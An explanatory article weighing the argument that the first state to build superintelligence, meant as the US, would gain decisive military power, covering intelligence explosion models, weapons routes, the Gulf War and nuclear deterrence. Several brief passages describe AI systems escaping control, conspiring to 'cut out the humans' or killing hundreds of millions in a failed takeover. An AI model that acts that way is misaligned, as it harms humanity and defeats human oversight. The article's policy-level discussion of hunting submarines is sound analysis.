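# Superintelligence as a decisive strategic asset: a US-led project, export controls and weapons of mass destruction

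## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers, company executives and officials argue that the first state to build it could dominate all others, and that the United States should therefore build it first and keep it from China, from rogue states such as North Korea, and from terrorists. They model this plan on the nuclear age, when states raced to build a new kind of weapon and the winner then tried to stop it spreading. Governments must already decide which chips companies may sell abroad, whether anyone may release a powerful model for free download, and how far the state should direct the work of private AI laboratories. These decisions depend on whether the argument is sound.

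### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. An AGI could do the job of almost anyone who works entirely through a computer, such as an accountant or a translator. A superintelligence would outperform the best people in nearly every field by roughly as much as a chess program on an ordinary laptop outperforms the world champion. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 survey of expert statements, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues found that some people use the term for a system that surpasses the brightest individual minds, and others for one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The weaker definition is enough for the argument about national power.

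Since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" has been the US federal government's official term for AI in general. In the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traces the order's definition to the existing entry for AI in the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, including an email spam filter. A federal announcement about "Super Intelligence" therefore does not indicate whether anyone is close to superintelligence. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term, so official documents now use both.

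An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. As long as people do most of that research, their number and ability limit its speed. Once AI systems can do it themselves, each improved system is also a better researcher, so the next improvement comes sooner. Compound interest is the nearest everyday comparison, though savings grow at a steady rate and an intelligence explosion would not. In *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online book group, KatjaGrace (2014) asked readers why they would expect money to grow steadily and intelligence abruptly. One reader answered that using intelligence to improve one's own mind is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society.

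A lead is how much earlier one developer or state reaches a given capability than another. A lead of a few months matters little in most industries, but it might matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, because the developer in front would have better automated researchers and could use them to pull further ahead.

Several terms concern what a state might guard or withhold. Compute is the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. A laboratory that knows how to build a model still can't do so without it. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model, and because they are stored as a file, anyone who gains access to them can copy them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can cut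 off a user's access. Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to listed countries or users.

The argument depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, even if they combine. A company would have the commercial equivalent if all its competitors could merge and still not catch up. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from the power to destroy, which may be much easier to acquire. Russia, for example, can destroy American cities without being able to dominate the United States.

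Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a lower bar, a level of advantage sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala had in mind an AI that acts too early, fails to take over, and kills hundreds of millions of people anyway. The distinction also applies to human actors. A terrorist group with an engineered pathogen might kill on that scale without gaining power over anyone, so the case for keeping AI from terrorists does not depend on their being able to take power.

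### The seven premises

The argument breaks down into seven premises.

1. **Superintelligence may come soon and suddenly.** "Soon" means within years. "Suddenly" means that an intelligence explosion carries AI from about human level to far beyond it in perhaps a year. The suddenness matters more to the argument than the date, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up.
2. **Its first holder gains decisive military and economic power.** An enormous workforce of automated scientists and engineers would compress decades of weapons development into a few years, and robot factories would turn out the results in quantity.
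3. **That power holds even against nuclear-armed states.** Without this premise the leading state might be far richer and better armed than China or Russia, and their surviving warheads would still deter it.
4. **Controls on chips and model weights can keep superintelligence from rivals and terrorists.** Chips are physical goods that a few firms make. Weights are a file that someone may steal or publish. The premise needs the controls to work on both.
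5. **The United States can and should lead the building of it, with the state in charge.** This bundles together a claim about American ability, a claim that American leadership is desirable, and a preference for government direction over private companies. It is possible to accept any one of them and refuse the rest.
6. **A US lead makes the transition safer.** A developer two years ahead can stop for six months to check that its systems obey it. One that is two months ahead probably won't dare to. A clear winner could also offer the losers a bargain, with a share of the benefits in return for a promise not to build superintelligence of their own.
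7. **The US government can be trusted with the result.** The power to dominate China would also be power over American voters, courts and legislators, so something has to restrain whoever commands it.

The effect on the argument depends on which premise fails. If nuclear deterrence survives, contrary to premise 3, an American lead is still worth having, but coming second is no longer a catastrophe, and the case for haste is much weaker. If the controls in premise 4 leak, the lead shrinks, and so does the extra safety expected under premise 6. If premise 7 is false, the truth of premises 2 and 3 makes matters worse, because an untrustworthy government would then hold power that nobody could resist.

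The argument also depends on an unnumbered assumption that people can control a superintelligence once they have built it. The word "holder" in premise 2 presupposes this, and premise 6 amounts to a claim that a lead makes control more likely.

### From Bostrom to a national programme

The idea is older than the present rivalry with China, and its originator, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, saw both benefits and dangers in it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. This "singleton" could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could form if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) and used that lead to stop others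 from catching up. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and saw benefits in one because it could end arms races. But Bostrom also warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", and that trying to create one by force against opponents with significant power could be costly and risky. One outcome that Bostrom thought a good singleton might help the world avoid was a single state gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else.

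Nine years later, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Members of the book group soon tried the definition on historical cases, and it was hard to apply even though the outcomes were known. Under KatjaGrace's post, one reader suggested that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, could have let the United States dominate the world with its first few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. The first reader also raised the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, and someone objected that large numbers of local rebels had joined the few hundred Spaniards.

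Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the concept into a programme for one country in *Situational Awareness*, a series of linked essays published in June 2024. He first extrapolates from the growth of "effective compute", a measure that combines spending, hardware and better algorithms, which he counts in factors of ten. In his account, roughly four years of this growth took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschool child (GPT-2) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4), and a second jump of similar size would reach AGI by about 2027. Millions of automated researchers would then compress a decade of AI progress into a year or less, leading to superintelligence.

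The third part discusses the obstacles. One is physical, since by about 2030 a single training cluster might cost over a trillion dollars and draw a hundred gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity. Others are the weak security of American laboratories and alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to act as its operators intend. The last is China. Aschenbrenner likens a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, and concludes that "the United States must win". A fourth part, "The Project", forecasts that the US government will take over the development of AGI, partly to protect its secrets and partly to keep private companies from becoming the most powerful actors in the world. So premise 7 requires only that the government be more trustworthy than the alternatives, even if it isn't wholly trustworthy.

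Others made similar but not identical arguments. In the longer preprint of their paper, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hopes that democracies can turn superior AI into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991". They also quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who compare a sole possessor of superintelligence to the conquistadors. Their own proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their attempts. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Critics responded quickly. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote that racing to superintelligence would undermine American national security. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a US–China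 race for AI dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost exclusively in the West and often by people who stand to gain from it.

### Three camps

Amadori and colleagues sort opinion about advanced AI into three doctrines. They work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two London organisations, and end their preprint with a plea for international limits on AI, so they are not neutral, but they document each camp in its own words. The dominance doctrine is the argument set out above, that the first actor to build superintelligence can easily neutralise everyone else's defences. Its adherents treat China as a serious contender and say the United States must try to win the race, but they don't predict that it will.

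Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and power of the technology, but expect humanity to lose control of it because they think alignment research is not on course to succeed in time. The replacement doctrine is the view that AI is an ordinary technology, though a very large one. On this view, machines take over some or most human work, while states, markets and the balance of power keep their basic form. The camps divide over the seven premises roughly as follows.

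| Premise | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Soon and sudden | Accepts | Accepts | Mostly rejects |
| 2. Decisive power for the first holder | Accepts | Rejects: the AI would hold the power, and no state would | Rejects |
| 3. Holds against nuclear states | Accepts | Rejects for any state, for the same reason | Rejects |
| 4. Controls can exclude others | Treats it as a task for policy | No common view | No common view |
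| 5. The US should lead | Accepts | Rejects, if leading means racing | Often accepts, for ordinary commercial and strategic reasons |
| 6. A US lead is safer | Accepts | Rejects: competition leads developers to cut corners | Sees less at stake |
| 7. Trust in the US government | Divided | Secondary, if nobody keeps control | Fears surveillance and concentrated wealth more than world rule |

Few people fit into only one camp. Amadori and colleagues name three fairly clean cases: Aschenbrenner for dominance, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for extinction, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun for replacement. Yudkowsky puts the risk of extinction above 95% and LeCun at zero. Yet even Aschenbrenner warns that, without a solution to alignment, superintelligences might "conspire to cut out the humans". Amodei fits all three camps. He hopes for a durable democratic advantage, has put the chance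 of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a future in which AI transforms work and medicine while the political order remains recognisable.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the disagreement is itself a danger. Nuclear deterrence rested on a shared understanding of what the weapons could do, and he asks whether it would have worked if leaders had disagreed greatly about how destructive the weapons were.

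## How superintelligence could give one state decisive power

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes three routes from superintelligence to power over other states. Automated scientists could design weapons decades ahead of anyone else's. Robots could build an economy and an arsenal too large for a rival to match. Superhuman hackers could disable the rival's forces without a battle. All three routes depend on premise 1, that AI will soon do research far faster than people can. The leading laboratories have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does, which provides some direct evidence on that premise.

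### How much AI speeds up AI research today

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its model Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to the company's own software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, so a test of judgement is more informative. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

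OpenAI measures working time instead. By mid-August 2026 its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (an agent is an AI system that works through multi-step tasks by itself). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day. That is probably too generous, because an agent can run all day and fail, and *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) warns against reading the figure as three additional researchers. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's target for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028.

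The dominance argument depends on how much AI speeds up research overall, and that speed-up is still modest. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in the same risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. This is consistent with the larger-sounding figures. If coding took up a third of a laboratory's time and AI did all of it instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace, the laboratory would run only 50% faster.

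The speed-up could grow quickly, though. The Next Web reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven previously. The Decoder describes a series of scenarios from Anthropic, in the last of which AI systems improve themselves at a pace limited only by compute. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if performance keeps rising predictably with model size, data and compute, as many laboratory leaders believe it will, but that other researchers are more sceptical. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers what would happen after AI reached human level in all areas. The median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two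 years and an 80% chance within thirty. The median respondent also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, but the researchers gave them before any laboratory had figures like those of 2026.

### A century of progress in a decade

The most detailed estimate of how far research could accelerate comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI is likely to drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. Their model is a standard one from the economics of growth:

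growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. β is set at 2.4 because the easy discoveries come first and each further advance takes more work.

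Research effort normally grows by about 4% a year, and technology improves by about 1.25%. To make technology improve ten times as fast, effort must first jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is roughly 10. It must then grow by about 40% a year to offset the rising difficulty of further progress. Over a decade, effort would have to increase 600-fold, which seems impossible for human researchers but may be easy for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even so, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the human total, a ten-million-fold increase. In their model, this produces more than 300 years of progress.

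Diminishing returns to research, a common objection to premise 1, are already in the model, and on these assumptions they don't prevent the acceleration. The harder problem is that research also needs laboratories, materials and time. Drug trials on people, for example, can't be hurried. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan each experiment with the equivalent of millions of years of thought, replace some experiments with simulations, and later run the rest with robots. They are less confident in a footnote, where they consider the possibility that extra researchers soon run out of tasks they can do in parallel. On that assumption, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, about thirteen times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case is then no longer clear.

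They also point out that average progress could reach a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science moved fast enough. This is a good reply for an economy but a weaker one for a weapon, because a new missile can't be produced until its engine, guidance and production line are all ready.

### Better weapons through faster research

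According to Aschenbrenner, automated scientists could bring military progress comparable to going from horses and trenches to stealth aircraft in under ten years. The results could include drone swarms, missile defences, new biological weapons and whole classes of weapon that nobody has yet imagined.

To give one state decisive power, AI must be good at the sciences behind weapons as well as at programming. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain that AI would first solve problems that require several kinds of expertise but have answers that are inexpensive to check. Examples include designing shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast), breaking codes and finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. Six mathematicians who produce one promising idea for a code-breaking algorithm in a year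 cost about a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand such ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all the ideas may be worthless, but the search is still worthwhile if one works.

Some sciences close to weapons work have already advanced sharply in this way. The same authors estimate that, at the rate of progress before 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have reached today's accuracy until the 2070s. One AI project proposed nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic materials, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier pace of about 2,500 a year. Yet in November 2025 these authors knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that a state with such a breakthrough would keep it secret, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that none exists.

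The armed forces must also be able to build what AI designs. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos expect AI to make science outpace defence programmes. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues worry that a rival's AI will find ways round such weapons before they enter service. The same delays would hold back the United States if it had superintelligence first and tried to build what it designed.

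### Robots that build more robots

The industrial route would shorten that delay. Once robots can do factory and construction work, they can build more robots, and the number of human workers no longer limits output. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and pictures millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The leader could then win by having more weapons, even against an enemy with weapons of similar quality.

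Factories that largely reproduce themselves would need robots that can handle unfamiliar work cheaply and reliably. They would also need mines, power stations and machine tools that expand as fast as the robots, and a government willing to allow that expansion. The evidence so far concerns only the robots. Carmakers such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tested humanoid robots in their plants, mostly for simple work such as carrying and placing parts. Such robots can evidently do some real factory work, but moving parts is much simpler than assembling a robot, and nobody has yet demonstrated a factory that largely reproduces itself.

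Faster economic growth is a slow way to gain power, even on optimistic assumptions. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the faster one is about a quarter larger after one year, twice as large after three years and ten times as large after ten. A lead of only a few months would therefore make little difference to their relative size.

The United States also looks least certain to come first on this route. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade China built about as much new electricity capacity as the whole United States has. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Dario Amodei's warnings of a Chinese lead leave out manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics, and that nobody explains how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. If the two countries developed capable robots within about a year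 of each other, the one that builds faster might overtake the one that invented them first.

### Superhuman hacking

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be decisive, because hacking needs no factories. The first superintelligences might break into an opponent's networks and shut down its armed forces before any state had deployed them widely.

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and software secure, can fail suddenly. SIKE was a candidate for a US encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers, and experts had studied it for years. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core. They did it without AI, by applying a 1997 theorem from another part of mathematics. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos think code-breaking is suited to cheap mass search, because new ideas often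 join distant fields and a computer can quickly check whether they work. They add that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents would find if a state set them to work on such problems.

Superhuman code-breaking is therefore quite plausible, but disabling an army takes more than breaking codes. The attacker has to get into networks that the defender may have cut off from the internet, remain there undetected, and strike everything important at about the same time, because after the first failures the defender will start disconnecting machines and falling back on radios and paper. Such an attack is hard to rehearse without giving it away. Defenders can also use AI to look for their own flaws. Once Castryck and Decru had published their attack on SIKE, its designers accepted that the scheme was insecure, and everyone knew to avoid it. A state that found a flaw would keep it secret, and *Superintelligence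 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

A successful attack would probably leave the target vulnerable for hours or days. The attacker would need conventional forces ready to act within that time to dominate it.

### What the Gulf War shows about a technological lead

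Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for premise 2 is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had time to entrench, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

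Stephen Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that technology only partly explains why the coalition lost so few troops in the 1991 Gulf War, 240 out of 795,000 by his count. The US Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its modern tanks. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the same modern tanks almost always lose mock battles to a skilled opposing force whose equipment simulates Soviet T-72s.

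Biddle argues that advanced weapons do more damage when the enemy makes mistakes. On 26 February 1991, in the Battle of 73 Easting, an American cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand in front of their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stopped no shells, and on the flat desert they showed American crews with thermal sights where every position was. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force, and many Iraqi crews mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters. Researchers later rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and changed a few conditions at a time.

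| Simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but don't dig in | About 2 |
| Both Iraqi errors; US has neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Both Iraqi errors; US advances in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

With both errors corrected, the Americans lose over 70% of their vehicles despite all their technology, and Iraqi losses fall from 86 to about 30. Biddle concludes that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make much less difference between armies of equal skill.

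This is a serious objection to using the Gulf War as a forecast, since a future opponent may fight better than Iraq did, but it doesn't refute premise 2. The table can also support Aschenbrenner's argument, because a single remaining error was enough to destroy the defenders, and few armies avoid every error. A superintelligence might supply skill along with technology, by planning the attack and spotting the enemy's mistakes as they happen. The simulation, which Biddle admits is no substitute for reality, tested only the technological gap of 1991. Nobody knows whether well-dug positions and prompt warnings would help against weapons a century more advanced.

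### How long a lead would have to be

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A simple illustrative calculation, using assumed inputs, helps to separate the size of that advantage from its duration.

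If AI makes military research run *a* times faster than it does now, and the leader has this ability L years before its rival, the leader gains *a* × L years of progress at today's pace during that time. The rival makes L years of progress in the same period, which matters little when *a* is large. The estimate of a century of progress in a decade corresponds to *a* = 10. At that rate, a one-year lead gives the leader 10 years of progress, and a three-month lead gives it 2.5 years. The leader would need a lead of two to three years to match the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years.

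New weapon designs give no military advantage until they are in service. If fielding a weapon takes F years, then when the rival catches up in research, the leader has fielded only *a* × (L − F) years of progress, or none if F is greater than L.

| Lead (with *a* = 10) | Progress in research | In use, if fielding takes 6 months | In use, if fielding takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 0 | 0 |
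| 1 year | 10 years | 5 years | 0 |
| 2 years | 20 years | 15 years | 0 |
| 3 years | 30 years | 25 years | 10 years |

A Columbia-class submarine takes eleven years to field, so the leader would need to be thirteen years ahead in research to have a Gulf War gap in deployed submarines. For a hacking tool, the fielding time F is close to zero, and the leader can use almost its whole research lead immediately. A long F delays the leader's advantage but doesn't eliminate it, because the leader's earlier designs keep entering service while the rival waits F years for its own. However, the delay gives the rival time to react.

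The result is just as sensitive to the speed-up *a*. Three months are worth 25 ordinary years only if research runs a hundred times faster, so the claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends on much faster progress than a century's worth in a decade. If Anthropic's current speed-up of less than two carried over to weapons research, a one-year lead would be worth less than two ordinary years.

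Espionage shortens L. If spies copy each new design three months after the leader's AI produces it, the rival is three months behind, even if its own laboratories are three years behind. At *a* = 10, the gap shrinks from 30 ordinary years to 2.5, and a rival that builds as fast as the leader will deploy each design no more than three months after the leader does. Theft of the model weights would be worse, because the rival would then have the automated researchers too. Aschenbrenner accepts this and warns that, without much better security, China could catch up through theft and then move faster by taking less care. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

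A leading state whose secrets leak might still have more chips to run automated researchers on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of compute, and China had 15%. If the number of automated researchers is proportional to compute, the United States could run five times as many. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for duplicated work, its research would be a little over three times as fast, even if both sides had identical software. This advantage is real but takes years to become large.

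### Slow diffusion

Many sceptics accept that AI will be brilliant but deny that a lack of intelligence is what limits national power. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, among others, for the point that even the best ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Fearon is a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

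Jeffrey Ding uses history to argue in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, more than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading industrial power, largely because it had enough mechanical engineers to bring machine tools into one trade after another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting them, and expect adoption to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, since owners had to redesign the buildings around it. Companies more than doubled their investment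 in AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but reorganising around a technology takes longer than buying it.

There are two good replies. AI that can do a whole job may need less reorganisation than electricity did, because an employer could give it the same instructions and software as a new hire. A state also doesn't have to transform its economy to gain a military advantage. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years with a concentrated effort, while most of its industry had no expertise in nuclear physics.

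The diffusion objection is therefore strongest against the industrial route, because that route involves the whole economy. It has some force against faster weapons research, since armies adopt new equipment slowly and have to retrain. It has very little force against hacking, because a small team with enough chips could act alone.

### How each superpower might gain or lose power from AGI

The fullest recent study of the two rivals is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and examines what would follow. CNAS concludes that neither country would automatically gain dominance by building AGI. The country that built it would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth, arms or influence, and in some cases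 this might not be workable.

CNAS names five ways AGI could shift power. Three of them, economic growth, control over the world's information and new military capabilities, mostly favour the country that has AGI. The other two, a large-scale loss of control over the AI and political effects at home, could hurt that country badly. The study recommends that Washington prepare programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, because social cohesion could deteriorate. An American government might thus win the race and use its advantage to manage the consequences, whereas the dominance argument assumes that the holder of superintelligence only gains.

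China may not be pursuing the same goal as the United States. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. If Ding is right, China could gain considerable power by spreading less capable AI widely while the United States concentrates on the frontier. CNAS also wants Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure abroad, which could give China influence even without the best model.

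The study divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. Premise 2 concerns the third phase, whose length is L in the calculation above. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops AGI first, which makes sense only if a state can catch up after coming second. It also warns that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, in which case neither government would know which of them was ahead or by how long.

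## Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

Premise 3 is that superintelligence would let its holder dominate even nuclear-armed states. Most specialists in nuclear strategy doubt this. Their case is strong if rivals have time to react, but weaker if AI advances faster than rivals can adapt.

### How second-strike capability protects weaker states

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Any nuclear attack on a state that has it would be suicidal, even for a much stronger enemy. The United States spreads its warheads among submarines, bombers and underground silos, so that no one kind of attack can destroy them all. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places.

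Nuclear weapons protect weak states because they let them devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. In an essay for the collection from Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by either. Now its own warheads make an invasion too dangerous. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one fighting for an advantage.

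Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American warheads did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They expect a country with AGI to win more wars of this kind even if every nuclear arsenal survives. If China built AGI first, the United States might lose its influence over the South China Sea but could still defend its own territory.

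### What a disarming strike requires

Strategists call an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike". In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says superintelligence would probably make one possible, and that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance".

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for this view. To defeat deterrence, an attacker has to destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. It also has to prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires when its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. The attacker's leaders also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has made this impossible, and that AI could make military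 hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. More accurate missiles could also use much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the leaders' moral restraint.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are hard to find because they are quiet and could be anywhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and sound becomes distorted as it travels. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

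AI could combine many weak signals of a submarine, such as faint sounds, the magnetic disturbance from its steel hull, and the slight surface wake that radar satellites can sometimes detect. Pimpale suggests also using satellites that shine lasers into the sea, which could reveal even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow it between detections. Most of today's drones can't stay at sea for long, and they can't communicate over long distances without revealing themselves.

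The defender can play recordings of submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers, sabotage enemy sensors, and keep its submarines in guarded waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. But satellites could still watch the lakes, and Lake Qinghai is only about thirty metres deep.

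Defenders don't always react in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, Moscow was slow to adapt, but the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet deterrent.

Mobile launchers are probably easier for AI to find. Satellites and aircraft collect more data than human analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training AI to recognise them. The AI doesn't need to find a truck's exact position, because the attacker can bombard a small area with several warheads. The defender's best countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, hide the real ones in tunnels and drive them faster. It can also move them at night or under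 cloud, although radar satellites work in both conditions. In a crisis, it could attack the satellites.

### Drones that disable weapons on the ground

Aschenbrenner also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that would slip into enemy territory, then find and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces. A recent attack, Operation Spider's Web, makes this more plausible. Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and destroyed strategic bombers on their airfields. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst who put the cost at $500 per drone and tens of millions of dollars per bomber. Moscow had long insisted that it might respond to a conventional attack on such forces with nuclear weapons, but this did not deter Ukraine.

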